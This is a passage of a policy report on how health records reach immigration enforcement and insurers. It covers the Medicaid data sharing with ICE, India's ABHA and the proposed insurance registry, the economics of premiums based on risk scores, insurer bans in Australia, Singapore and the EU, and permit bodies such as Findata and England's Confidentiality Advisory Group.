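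The government responded within a month. In February parliament passed a law that limited the data to contact tracing, except for investigations into a closed list of seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and rape. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. The law fell short of the original promise, but the decision was made publicly. When the government shut the system down in 2023, it deleted the data, apart from the records in the murder case.

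### US Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

The largest known transfer of health programme data for enforcement is under way in the United States. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, mostly covers citizens and legal residents. Its files also contain the names and addresses of people in the country unlawfully, because it pays for some of their emergency care and a few states use their own money to cover them more fully.

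From at least 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a published policy of not using Medicaid data to find people, and the Medicaid agency promised patients that it would use their information only to run its programmes. In June 2025 the agency began sending data to ICE. A formal agreement in July gave ICE direct access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. A group of states sued.

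Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the sharing for those states in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rested on the agencies' failure to consider, before reversing a long-standing promise, how the change would affect Medicaid or whether ICE could manage with less data. It did not rest on medical privacy, and federal law seemed to allow at least some sharing. The agencies had apparently opened all the records of all patients, when ICE mostly wanted the addresses of people in the country unlawfully.

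The agencies then wrote the missing justification, and in December the court accepted part of it. In its second order, under the same title, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on a statute that entitles the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, to any federal record of an alien's identity and location. The agencies may therefore share the immigration status, address, telephone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people who are not lawfully resident. The judge barred them from sharing anything else, including medical information and any data about citizens and permanent residents. If the agencies can't separate the permitted data from the rest, they may not share any of it.

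The ruling protects patients only in the 22 states that sued. The court placed no limits on what ICE can obtain in the other 28, the Bangor Daily News (2026) reported. The ruling also shows that the 2013 promise had little legal force. The agencies had to explain why they were breaking it, but they were allowed to do so because the statute already gave Homeland Security the right to the addresses.

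Separating patients who were in the country unlawfully from other patients then became essential. KFF, a health policy research organisation, had warned in an analysis quoted by Fortune (2026) that this would be impossible if the agency's data resembled the data researchers receive.

In January 2026, days after the order, the Medicaid agency sent ICE a file on millions of people that included legal residents. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. The states found out slowly. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (Attorney General of California, 2026) quotes months of letters in which government lawyers could not define who counted as unlawfully resident. By March the lawyers were proposing that ICE do the filtering and keep only the records of people with final deportation orders. This would have contradicted the court's order, which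 required the health agency to separate the data before ICE saw any of it.

The government agreed on 30 April to pause its use of the 22 states' data, according to Law360's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, and in late May the judge ordered a temporary halt to the sharing. More errors emerged in July. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reported that ICE had passed the January file to Palantir, and that the Medicaid agency had accidentally sent ICE the same file again. ICE deleted the new copy, then found that about six of its staff still had the January copy. An ICE official admitted that the agency couldn't promise it had found every version. Palantir told NPR that it had deleted the data on the government's instructions.

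Palantir also supplies ICE with ELITE, which comes close to the search of everyone described earlier. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports that agents see a map of possible deportation targets and can open a dossier on each. The tool gives each person's address a confidence score, using data from the health department and other agencies. The score depends on the address's source and how recent it is, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which cites 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100 as examples from the guide. A patient who gives a clinic her new address could therefore make herself easier to find. ICE said that it had not used the resent file for enforcement, and the court filings do not establish that the January file fed into ELITE.

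On 3 September the judge ruled that ICE may not have Medicaid data on people with valid visas, as Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reported. He was sceptical about giving ICE data on people with temporary protection from deportation, including those who arrived as children, and told the two sides to agree on how to protect people who are in the country lawfully for a limited time. The same month a New York judge refused to block a broader plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies. According to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, the non-profit groups challenging the plan had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.

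The harm to health care is harder to measure than the data transfers. State Medicaid officials gave sworn statements that immigrants were leaving the programme and avoiding emergency and preventive care. These officials were on one side of a lawsuit, and their evidence was largely what they and local clinics had seen, but the judge found it strong enough to conclude that the policy threatened to seriously disrupt Medicaid. A court order can't easily restore the confidence of patients who have already stopped seeking care.

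## Insurer access: claims, pricing and refusal of cover

Most patients want their insurer to read some of their records, because otherwise it won't pay the hospital. Insurers would also like to see a person's records before agreeing to cover them. The same diagnosis that supports a claim can lead an insurer to refuse cover.

### Settling a claim and choosing a customer

An insurer settles a claim by deciding whether a policy pays for a particular treatment. Underwriting comes earlier, when the insurer decides whether to cover a person, on what terms and at what price.

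| | Settling a claim | Underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| When | Meena has had treatment, or is about to | Meena applies for a policy |
| What the insurer wants to know | Did the hospital give this treatment, and does the policy cover it? | How much is she likely to cost? |
| Useful records | The bill, tests and discharge summary for one illness | Almost anything about her past |
| If the insurer gets it wrong | She or the hospital can produce the documents and appeal | Nobody can tell from her case alone |

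If Meena breaks her wrist, the insurer needs the X-ray, the bill and the discharge summary to settle the claim, and a consent artefact can limit its access to those documents and that week. A request for underwriting is much harder to limit, because almost every fact about a person helps a little to predict their costs.

The two kinds of access overlap when a claim is large, because insurers often search the patient's older records for an illness missing from the application form and reject the claim if they find one. The Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) restricted this practice in 2024. After five years of continuous cover, an insurer can't contest a claim over something the customer failed to disclose, unless there was fraud. An insurer also can't underwrite a customer afresh at renewal unless the customer wants more cover. A risk score therefore matters most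 when someone first applies or changes insurer.

### How one number joins the two

Suppose Meena's employer covers its staff through a group policy, which usually doesn't require each employee to answer medical questions. She spends three days in hospital with a kidney infection. The hospital sends the claim through the national claims exchange with her ABHA number attached, and the insurer pays and keeps the diagnosis on record.

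Two years later she leaves the job and applies to a second insurer for her own policy. That insurer has her answers on a form and perhaps a medical test. The kidney infection is in the first insurer's files, under an employee number and one spelling of her name. If both companies identify customers by ABHA number and have some way to exchange records, the second insurer can find the old claim with a single query.

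The first insurer already holds the claim in its own system, so no hospital has to release anything and the request doesn't need to go through ABDM's consent manager. Meena therefore gets no notification in her record app. Her only consent might be a ticked box on the second insurer's application form. The second insurer now uses the diagnosis, which she gave the first insurer to get a bill paid, to set her premium or decide whether to cover her at all.

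### What India requires of insurers now

The Health Data Management Policy lets insurers see a patient's records only with consent. The health minister confirmed this in reply to a question in parliament and said the same applies to drug companies (Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, *Health Data of Patients*, 2022).

The same reply described the policy as "a guidance document" that sets minimum standards. The policy doesn't prevent an insurer from refusing to quote until the applicant agrees to share her records, and an applicant who needs cover will usually agree. According to Panda's *Consent of clients must to use Aadhaar for e-KYC*, the regulator took a similar line on Aadhaar in 2017, allowing insurers to get a client's details from the Aadhaar authority only with voluntary consent.

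From May 2027, the DPDP Act's stricter rule limits consent to necessary data. Kanjamala, Viswanathan and Viswanathan argue in *From appetite to austerity* that this ends the practice of making a policy conditional on consent to marketing or profiling. They also describe how insurers reuse underwriting data for claims, fraud checks, negotiations with reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and internal research, often citing purposes as vague as "risk management". Many of these practices are legally vulnerable on a strict reading of the Act.

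They leave open whether an insurer may turn away someone who withholds data it considers essential. The answer probably depends on the data. In their example, an applicant for physical disability cover refuses to reveal her mental health history, and she has a good argument that the insurer doesn't need it. An applicant for health insurance who refuses to reveal her diabetes is in a weaker position, because diabetes affects the cost of covering her. The necessity test could stop insurers from collecting irrelevant data, but it does little to protect people whose relevant data counts against them.

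The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva points out that an insurer's risk scores may be personal data when they are linked to a named person. If so, Meena could ask the insurer for a summary of the data it holds about her. That would help her discover a score, but not necessarily change it.

### ABHA as an insurance identity

On 19 November 2026, IRDAI's chairman, Ajay Seth, said at an event in Mumbai that the regulator was considering using ABHA to identify health insurance policyholders, with links to hospital systems. According to the Free Press Journal's *IRDAI To Set Up Two Working Groups* (2026), he said that insurers could then do "a better underwriting and offer a more competitive price to that individual". He added that the proposal would help to identify members of group policies, since people move between group and individual cover. Meena is an example of someone who moves between the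 two.

Using ABHA in this way would help insurers tell customers apart and let someone who changes jobs prove how long she has been insured, which counts towards the waiting periods in a new policy. Neither benefit requires the new insurer to see her diagnoses, and a system could confirm only the dates of her earlier cover.

The more competitive individual price that Seth described would be based on what the insurer knows about that person, so someone whose history looks expensive would be offered a worse one. Business Standard's *Irdai chief flags insurers seeking personal data before premium quotes* (2026) reported that he also argued that day that a larger pool of customers lets insurers manage risk better and that smaller pools make products more expensive. Individual pricing conflicts with the aim of larger pools because it divides a large pool into smaller ones.

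Seth also warned companies that demand personal data before quoting a price, and likened the practice to charging a toll. He wants customers to be able to compare products and prices without giving personal details. This rule is sensible for comparison websites but hard to combine with individual underwriting, because an insurer that prices by medical history can't give a firm price without knowing that history. A published price would have to be either the same for everyone of a given age or a starting figure that rises once the insurer has seen the records. According to a study Seth cited, nearly 85% of Indian insurers already use AI in some form.

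### The Public Insurance Registry

IRDAI published a consultation paper on a Public Insurance Registry on 1 September 2026. The registry would let insurers, banks, government departments and others find and verify insurance records now scattered among companies. A family could trace a dead relative's life policy, and a customer could see all her policies and claims together.

The regulator's press release, reprinted in TaxGuru's *IRDAI Proposes Public Insurance Registry as Digital Public Infrastructure for Insurance*, lists underwriting and pricing among insurers' intended uses of the registry. Banks and other lenders could "use insurance signals in lending". The release doesn't define "signals", but if the term includes claims, a hospital claim might affect a loan application.

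The proposed controls mostly concern where the records are and who may connect:

- The records stay with the insurers and other institutions that hold them. The registry is a "common layer" for finding and exchanging them, as Business Standard's *Irdai Public Insurance Registry* (2026) put it.
- Only authorised participants can use it.
- The framework is meant to be consent-driven, according to Prokerala's *IRDAI proposes public insurance registry to create integrated, transparent insurance ecosystem* (2026).
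- Researchers get access to approved anonymised datasets.

None of these controls would hide Meena's kidney infection from the second insurer. It would be an authorised participant, underwriting would be an approved use, and it could obtain her consent on the application form. Leaving the records where they are doesn't help either, for the same reason that ABDM's federated design doesn't stop anyone from matching two tables. A much stronger control would separate the uses, letting an insurer see a claim when handling it but only the dates of earlier cover when handling an application.

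The regulator may still choose this. It describes the uses as conceptual, asked for comments on privacy and consent by 30 September, and has given no launch date. Outlook Money's *One Place To Track All Your Insurance* (2026) points out that an error in someone's claims history could raise a premium or lead to a refusal, so people need a simple way to correct it. That would deal with false records, but it wouldn't help Meena, because her claim is accurate.

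In 2021 IRDAI had already drafted regulations to move policyholder data to the Insurance Information Bureau, which collects industry statistics. *IRDAI's move to risk policyholder's data privacy, create data monopoly* (Jagannathan, 2021) reported that industry experts objected to the privacy risk and to one body controlling the data. The 2026 registry design stores little data centrally, which answers much of this criticism. However, according to C4S Courses' *The Public Insurance Registry (PIR)*, a summary for exam students, the bureau would run the registry as a subsidiary of the regulator, and the registry would connect with health databases. The press release mentions neither a link with health databases nor an insurance score, although Whalesbook's *India's Public Insurance Registry Faces Privacy Scrutiny* compared the plan to credit scoring and warned that poorer customers might find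 insurance harder to afford.

### The premium for one million people

Suppose all one million people scored earlier want insurance against the illness that 20,000 of them will develop within five years, and each case costs 500,000 rupees to treat. Treating all the cases costs 10 billion rupees. An insurer that charges everyone the same needs 10,000 rupees from each person for the five years, before expenses and profit.

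If the company prices by score, each group pays for its own illnesses. The model flags 114,000 people, of whom 16,000 fall ill, so a flagged person's premium is

16,000 × 500,000 / 114,000 ≈ 70,200 rupees.

The other 886,000 people include 4,000 who fall ill, so each of them pays

4,000 × 500,000 / 886,000 ≈ 2,260 rupees.

The result depends on how good the model is. The table adds a model with an AUC of 0.76 (Delphi-2M's average across diseases) and a hypothetical model that makes no mistakes.

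| Model | Premium if flagged (rupees) | Premium if not flagged (rupees) | Flagged people who never claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| AUC of 0.76 | 36,900 | 6,800 | 93% |
| The model in the example | 70,200 | 2,260 | 86% |
| Perfect | 500,000 | 0 | None |

Premiums total 10 billion rupees in every row. Unless scoring also prevents some illness, it changes only who pays for treatment. In the example, it moves about 6.9 billion rupees of the cost from unflagged people to flagged ones, and the 98,000 flagged people who never fall ill pay 5.9 billion of this. With a perfect model, the people who are going to fall ill pay the full price of their own treatment in advance, so insurance no longer benefits them.

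### The insurers' case

Insurers fear that customers will know more about their own risk than the company does. Low-risk customers would then find the premium a bad bargain and leave. The company would have to charge the rest more, which would make more people leave. Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof described it in *The Market for "Lemons"* in 1970, with medical insurance for older Americans as one of his examples.

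The figures show how fast this can go. Suppose that the flagged people all stay and some of the unflagged leave.

| Unflagged people who leave | People still insured | Premium needed (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Half | 557,000 | 16,200 |
| 80% | 291,200 | 28,800 |
| All | 114,000 | 70,200 |

By the end of this process, the flagged people pay the same as they would have if the company had scored them, and nobody else has insurance. An insurer can reasonably argue that its customers would have been better off if it had scored them from the start.

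This has happened on a small scale at Harvard University. In 1995 Harvard began paying the same contribution towards whichever health plan an employee chose, so staff had to pay the full extra price of the most generous plan. Younger and healthier people left that plan for cheaper ones, its premium rose, and the university dropped it within three years, as David Cutler and Sarah Reber showed in 1998.

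The worry may become more pressing in India, because Aarogya Setu 2.0 already offers its users AI health insights based on their linked records. If healthy people learn from the app that they are healthy, some will decide not to buy insurance. But private cover is voluntary and many Indians have none, so scoring could also bring many people into insurance for the first time. A young worker who won't pay 10,000 rupees might pay 2,260. This is the best argument for Seth's "more competitive price".

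### The case for pooling

The main reply is that people buy health insurance to share the cost of bad luck, and that poor health is mostly bad luck. The flagged people paying 70,200 rupees are older, had an illness years ago, or take a tablet similar to those sick people take, and they can't do much about any of these.

An actuary would answer that, when they bought the policy, the flagged people were seven times as likely as the average person to fall ill, so the price isn't unfair just because 86% of them stayed well. Similarly, a house on a flood plain costs more to insure even if it never floods. The comparison is fair, but high flood premiums also discourage people from building on flood plains, whereas a high health premium can't change whether someone has already had a kidney infection. It might discourage her from seeing a doctor about it if she expects the record to reach her next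 insurer.

A second argument for the pool is that people can't insure against a bad score once it exists. Before anyone is scored, each of the million people has an 11.4% chance of being flagged. Their expected premium under scoring is still 10,000 rupees, but they would pay 70,200 if flagged and 2,260 if not. Anyone who dislikes risk enough to want insurance should prefer the pool. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made the general point in 1971 that even correct information can leave everyone worse off in advance if it arrives before they have insured themselves.

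Many customers don't know their own risk, although the insurers' argument also assumes they do. A pool of such customers can be quite stable until one company starts scoring applicants. Suppose a rival offers the unflagged people a premium of 5,000 rupees. They save half, the rival makes about 2,740 rupees on each of them, and the first company is left with the flagged people. It then has to score its own applicants or go out of business. An insurer therefore can't keep pooling its customers unless its rivals do too, and a voluntary code would fail as soon as one company ignored it.

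Which side is right depends on whether healthy people can leave. In the Netherlands they can't easily, because the law requires everyone to buy basic health insurance. Insurers must accept every applicant and charge the same price for the same policy. A central fund pays insurers more for members with higher predicted costs, so that a company with many diabetic members isn't ruined. The Dutch therefore use risk scores much like an underwriter's, but to move money between insurers rather than to charge patients more. In a voluntary market such as India's, banning scores would protect flagged people but leave insurers exposed to a spiral of rising premiums and departing healthy members, unless the government also subsidised premiums or got most people to join. PM-JAY avoids the problem because taxes pay for it and its members pay no premium.

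### English hospital records and the actuaries

Health systems have given insurers national data before, usually without names. In February 2014 *The Daily Telegraph* reported that the NHS Information Centre, a predecessor of NHS Digital, had sold an actuaries' society 13 years of English hospital records, covering 47 million patients, for £2,220. The actuaries studied how often people develop the conditions that critical illness policies cover, combined the records with lifestyle data from a credit-checking company, and advised insurers on refining their premiums. The advice implied higher prices for most customers under 50.

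Nobody looked up a particular customer. The records had no names, but they had enough detail to link each patient's admissions. In the terms used earlier, the actuaries trained on the records and insurers then scored other people. A rule that protected only identified records would have allowed all of this.

The news came out just as the health service was preparing care.data, a scheme to collect family doctors' records centrally. NHS England postponed the scheme that month and closed it in 2016. The Information Centre's successor admitted that the request should have been scrutinised more closely. In June 2014, a review by Nick Partridge, one of the successor's directors, found that the Information Centre had often kept poor records of what it released and to whom.

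Parliament changed the law within three months. Section 122 of the Care Act 2014 lets the successor body share information only for the provision of health or social care or the promotion of health, which excludes pricing a critical illness policy. But the section doesn't mention insurers, and "the promotion of health" could cover an insurer's wellness programme for its members. The section also binds only the successor body, so an insurer can still ask an applicant for permission to get a report from her family doctor, under a 1988 law that lets her see the report first.

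### South Korea's claims data

South Korea has one public health insurer for the whole population, and a separate agency, the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service, checks the claims. Many Koreans also buy private policies. In 2017 a member of the National Assembly disclosed that the agency had sold sample datasets, at 300,000 won each, to eight private insurers and two insurance research institutes between 2014 and 2017. The datasets contained no names and had about 64 million patient entries in total, though the same person could appear in several samples. Critics objected that insurers could use them to design policies that excluded the illnesses most likely to cost money, and the agency stopped the sales.

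In 2020 South Korea amended its privacy law to let organisations use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, for scientific research without consent. The government interpreted this to include commercial research. In July 2021 the claims agency approved applications from six private insurers to use its data. Two months later the public insurer, which holds much of the same information, rejected requests from five insurers because their research plans were not scientific enough.

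Two public bodies applied the same law to similar requests from the same industry and reached opposite decisions. South Korea had removed the need for consent and left the decision to whoever held the data. India could end up in a similar position, because Clause 29 of its policy allows sharing for the development of diagnostic products and the DPDP Act's research exemption contains no rule about insurers.

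### Three statutory bans

Australia, Singapore and the European Union have each written a ban on insurers into law. They protect different data.

| | Australia | Singapore | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | My Health Records Act, as amended in 2018 | Health Information Act, passed in January 2026 | Article 54 of the European Health Data Space Regulation |
| In force | Yes | Expected in early 2027 | March 2029 |
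| Data protected | Records obtained through My Health Record | Records in the national repository | Records obtained for secondary use under the regulation |
| Forbidden uses | Insurance and employment | Insurance and employment, apart from listed medical examinations | Excluding people from insurance or changing their premiums, and other decisions that harm them |
| Asking a customer for her own record | Forbidden | Outside the ban on clinicians' access | Not covered |
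| The same facts from a doctor's files | Allowed | Allowed with consent, if relevant | Not covered |

**Australia** has the broadest ban on asking, introduced by the same 2018 law that required police to get a court order. Section 70A covers both underwriting (deciding whether to offer a policy) and deciding whether a policy pays for a particular event, so insurers can't use the national record even to settle a claim. The Health Consumers' Council's *How your My Health Record* (2019) explains to patients that nobody may look at their record, or ask them what is in it, for insurance or employment. An insurer that told Meena to open the app and read out her diagnoses would break the law.

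The 2018 Act also stops insurers from getting data the way the English actuaries did. Under section 16 in the Australian Government's *My Health Records Amendment (Strengthening Privacy) Act 2018* (2018), the system's operator can't provide de-identified data to a private health insurer or any other insurer, so insurers can't train pricing models on the national records, even with names removed. The operator, the privacy commissioner and the head of the health department can each seek an injunction against someone who breaks the Act, according to the version published by the Australian Government (2026).

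Section 71, quoted in the Australian Privacy Foundation's *APF Submission to Review of My Health Record Legislation 2020* (2021), creates the first gap by limiting the prohibitions to information obtained by using the My Health Record system. The clinic that uploaded a blood test still has the original, so a life insurer can get the same result by asking the applicant to authorise the clinic to send its notes. Information that a doctor copies from the national record into her own notes probably falls outside the ban too.

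Patients may also use their own records as they like. A note in the 2018 Act makes clear that a nominated representative can't use a record for insurance, "even though a healthcare recipient may do so". Healthy applicants can therefore volunteer a clean record, which casts suspicion on those who don't, as Peppet described, even though the insurer isn't allowed to ask for one. A court might well treat an advertised discount for showing the record as asking for it.

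In Australia, the ban matters more for life and income protection insurance, which companies price by medical history, than for private health insurance, where a separate law already stops insurers from setting premiums by a person's health.

**Singapore** requires every healthcare provider to contribute key information to a single repository, the National Electronic Health Record, so insurer access matters more there than in a voluntary system. The health ministry told doctors in January that using the repository for insurance is "strictly prohibited and an offence", according to The Straits Times' *Patients must be notified, give consent for their health information*. Doctors also may not open the record to fill in a patient's insurance form, according to a report on the parliamentary debate by the national health technology agency Synapxe (2026).

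The ban has one exception, which the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Health Information Bill to Support Coordinated Care Across Singapore's Healthcare Ecosystem* describes as a specified list of medical examinations that the law requires or permits. Medical Protection's *Changes on the horizon with the new Health Information Act* traces the list to a schedule of the Act. A closed list is easy to check, but it could grow one examination at a time, so each addition deserves the same debate as the original ban.

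Singapore treats doctors' own notes more carefully than Australia does. A doctor may send an insurer only what is necessary and relevant to a claim or an underwriting decision, and only with the patient's consent, even if the doctor has signed a contract that lets the insurer inspect and audit records. That should stop an insurer from collecting a whole file to check one bill. Underwriting is still permitted, so insurers still receive an applicant's relevant history. The ban on access also applies to people who can log in to the repository, but this restriction on clinicians wouldn't stop an insurer from asking a patient to show the summary on her own phone.

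**The European Union** restricts how health data is used as well as who can access it. Article 54 forbids anyone who obtains health data under the regulation's secondary-use rules from using it to exclude people from an insurance contract, change their premiums, or take other decisions that harm them. It protects groups as well as individuals. This matters for pricing models, because an insurer could charge more to all women over 40 who take Meena's blood pressure tablet without ever looking up Meena. The English actuaries' project would probably have been illegal under Article 54, although nobody in it made a decision about a named patient.

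The article protects data obtained through a permit, and insurers can avoid it in three ways. They can use claims data they already hold, unless they obtained it through a permit. They can read published research that others lawfully carried out with a permit. They can also ask customers for their records, which customers have a right to download free of charge under the same regulation. Buying a model that a university trained under a permit might be a fourth way, as it was for the insurer in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example. National insurance laws and the GDPR fill some of these gaps, to different degrees in different countries.

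### Closing the gap for the customer's own record

In Britain, section 184 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for a company to require people, as a condition of providing a service, to supply health records they obtained by using their legal right to see their data. The law targets insurers' and employers' past practice of having applicants request their complete files and pass them on, instead of asking the doctor for a relevant extract. Insurers can still ask for a doctor's report in the ordinary way.

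India would need such a rule more than most countries because ABDM puts records on patients' own phones and makes them easy to send. It couldn't simply copy the Australian ban, because ABDM has no central medical record to protect. A ban on access to hospital records also wouldn't cover insurers' own claims files, which hold the history most useful to an underwriter. To cover every source, a ban would have to apply to the decision about price or cover, whatever data the insurer used.

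The United States has had a rule of this kind since 2014. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers selling policies to individuals and small businesses can't refuse anyone because of their health, and can vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, place and family size. The rule applies whether a company learned about someone's diabetes from a hospital, a claim or a model. But insurers found other ways to discourage expensive customers. In 2015 Douglas Jacobs and Benjamin Sommers reported that 12 of the 48 plans they examined made patients pay at least 30% of the price of every common drug in one class of HIV drugs. People with HIV who compared plans would have gone elsewhere. Regulators therefore have to check a policy's terms as well as its price.

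IRDAI already has a similar rule that stops insurers from underwriting existing customers afresh at renewal. It could extend the rule to people who move from a group policy to an individual one, so that their years of cover carried over without their diagnoses. The change would be much easier to make now, before the regulator has written the registry's specifications and insurers have based their prices on the joined data.

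## Permit bodies and access logs

A ban on using health records to set premiums works only if someone can find out how the records are used. Countries have tried two designs. A permit body approves or rejects each request to use health data for secondary purposes, so it can stop a project before anyone opens a file. An access log records each time someone opens a patient's record and lets the patient see these entries, so it can expose misuse afterwards and may discourage it.

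### One application to Findata

Finland created its permit body, Findata, under a 2019 law on the secondary use of health and social data. Suppose a team at a Finnish university needs ten years of diagnoses, blood tests and prescriptions for several hundred thousand people to build a dialysis model like the one in Meena's hospital.

Where the data are held determines who grants access. According to Suomi.fi's *Data permit for secondary use social and health register data*, a page on the Finnish government's services website, a research team needs a Findata permit if it combines registers from several organisations or uses records from private clinics. University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*, a guide for researchers, adds to these cases any use of data in Kanta, the national service that stores Finns' prescriptions and patient records. A team using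 only one public hospital's records usually asks that hospital for access. Drug trials and other clinical research with participants' informed consent mostly fall outside the Act. A team that wants only totals, such as the number of Finns who started dialysis last year, can send a simpler data request.

The team applies through an online form. Findata checks that the purpose is one the law allows, such as scientific research, statistics, teaching or planning by public authorities. Product development is also allowed, but the 2019 law gave companies only statistics for it, so a company that wanted to train a model on individual patients' histories had to show that its work was scientific research. Findata also checks that the team has asked only for data it needs and has said who will handle them.

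If Findata approves the application, it collects the data from each register, matches the rows by personal identity code and replaces the codes with pseudonyms. The University of Eastern Finland tells its researchers that permits applied for since 1 May 2022 allow individual-level data to be released only into audited secure environments. The team's analysts log in to one of these, train the model there and take away only results that can't be traced to a patient. Unlike OpenSAFELY's users, they can see the rows as they work.

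Findata took a median of 82 days to decide on permit applications in 2024, and its fastest decision took ten days, according to *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a summary of Findata's annual review by the research company Quantify Research. The law then allows up to 60 working days, or about 84 calendar days, for delivering the data. An applicant might therefore wait about five and a half months to receive any data.

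In its first years Findata charged 1,000 euros for a decision on an application from within the European Economic Area and 115 euros an hour for preparing the data. A dataset that took 40 hours to extract and link would add 4,600 euros, and the applicant would also pay rent for the secure environment. Some register holders charge separately. Kela, the social insurance institution, has a price list for the data it releases, including data released under Findata's permits.

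### Permits, refusals and delay

Findata received 316 applications in 2024 and made 340 decisions, some of them presumably on applications from the year before. Quantify Research's summary doesn't give the number of refusals, but its other figures suggest there were few.

| Findata's decisions in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| New permits | 114 |
| Changes to existing permits | 183 |
| Data requests | 22 |
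| Everything else, including any refused permits | 21 |
| Total | 340 |

If the first three rows count only approvals, Findata refused at most 21 applications, or 6%. This could mean that people with bad projects don't apply, or that they narrow their plans after Findata's staff question them. It could also mean that Findata approves nearly everything with the right paperwork. The totals fit both explanations equally well. Findata could settle the question by publishing its reasons for each refusal and counting the applications its staff made applicants cut down.

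The delay is easier to document. More than half of the decisions were changes to permits that Findata had already granted, which are usually simpler, so the wait for a new permit was probably longer than 82 days. Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a law firm's summary, reports that several groups had criticised the law as difficult to apply and unclear in relation to other rules. Finland's parliament has since voted for a reform covering applications, permits, anonymisation, costs, cooperation with foreign researchers and how far the law applies to clinical research, which largely matches the earlier complaints.

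Long waits also affect patients. A doctoral student with four years of funding loses more than a tenth of that time waiting for the data. The student may choose a dataset from another country or a question that needs no permit instead, and nobody records the studies that researchers give up this way.

Findata's main advantage over the arrangement that allowed Foresight is that it is independent of the applicants and has no stake in whether a university finishes its model. Doctors and patients would therefore have had a separate decision to inspect and challenge. But Findata might well have approved Foresight, because training a general prediction model in a secure environment is easy to describe as scientific research.

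A permit also gives less control over what happens after the project ends. If the finished model contains no personal data, European privacy law no longer covers it. Other limits can still apply, as Business Turku's *How to navigate the Finnish Health Data Landscape* (2026) explains. In one example, an agreement lets a company use anonymised data about a device only to improve the service, and forbids it to resell or publish the data. A permit body could set the same condition for a trained model, but it would then need a way to detect violations.

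### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation will soon require every EU member state to have a body like Findata, called a "health data access body". The regulation covers both patients' access to their own records and secondary use. For secondary use, anyone who holds health data, including hospitals and private companies, must supply the data when the national body grants a permit. Article 53 lists the permitted purposes.

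| Purpose | Who may apply |
|---|---|
| Protecting public or occupational health | Public bodies |
| Policy-making and regulation | Public bodies |
| Official statistics | Public bodies |
| Teaching in health or care | Anyone |
| Health research, including product development and training, testing and evaluating algorithms | Anyone |
| Improving care for one person using data about others | Anyone |

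This list settles whether training an AI model is a proper purpose, a question Finland's 2019 law left to Findata's interpretation of "scientific research". The work must relate to health or care and aim to benefit the people who will use the results, including health administrators as well as patients and clinicians. A model that predicts which patients will be expensive could therefore qualify, even though the American software that did this ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients. To catch this problem, an access body would have to examine what the developers had chosen to predict, which Article 53 does not require.

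The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* also bans some uses of the data outright, such as making harmful decisions about people. Article 54 bars insurers from using the data to set premiums and bans its use for advertising.

An access body has three months to decide on a complete application, and can take three more for a complex one. Data holders then have up to three months to supply the data, and the body has two months to make them available in a secure environment. If each step took the full time without an extension, the university team would wait eight months, compared with the five and a half estimated for Finland. A permit can last ten years. Only non-personal data may leave the secure environment, so a model that had memorised patients' records would have to stay inside.

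Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. But opting out does not affect permits that the access body has already granted. If someone opts out the day after a ten-year permit begins, her records may stay in that project's data until the permit ends, and a developer could keep training new versions of a model on them. Member states may pass laws that override the opt-out for public bodies and for research of important public interest, if the data cannot be obtained in any other way. A million people in England registered an opt-out in one month of 2021, so a government that quietly overrode the choice would take a political risk.

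An access body can revoke a permit and bar the user from the system for up to five years. It can also fine a user up to 20 million euros, or 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for using the data for a forbidden purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment or trying to identify patients. The upper limit for lesser breaches is 10 million euros or 2%.

According to *The European Health Data Space is in force*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, the regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025 and applies generally from 26 March 2027. Secondary use of most kinds of data starts in March 2029, and genetic and some other data follow in 2031. From 2035, countries outside the Union can join the network through which access bodies share data. The Union has agreed on a procedure, but until 2029 there can be no evidence that the regulation has stopped any misuse.

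Having many access bodies may cause problems before then. In South Korea, two public agencies interpreted the same research rule in opposite ways when private insurers asked for claims data. The European list of permitted purposes is more precise, but 27 countries could still interpret phrases such as "benefiting end-users" differently, and a company that needs data from only one country can apply where approval seems most likely.

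### England's Confidentiality Advisory Group

In England, doctors owe patients a duty of confidence that normally prevents anyone from using identifiable records for research or planning without consent. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 lets the authorities set this duty aside for medical purposes. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, whose members include clinicians, researchers and lay people, advises on each application, and the Health Research Authority then decides on research projects and the health secretary on other uses.

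The group mainly asks whether the applicant needs to proceed without consent. It expects a team to ask patients for consent if it can, as when there are only 300 of them, and to work without names if it can. It also expects applicants to tell patients about the project, give them a way to object, and usually respect the national opt-out. It publishes minutes with its reasons and conditions, so outsiders can judge its reasoning case by case, which Findata's annual totals don't allow.

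The group has dealt with scoring whole populations since 2013, when NHS England applied on behalf of schemes that combine hospital and family doctors' records to predict who will need an emergency admission. The health secretary approved the schemes on the group's advice, with conditions. A patient's own practice could see the names behind the scores, because it could offer help, but the bodies that paid for local care could see the results only without names. These conditions separate computing a score from acting on it, which few of the rules in other countries do.

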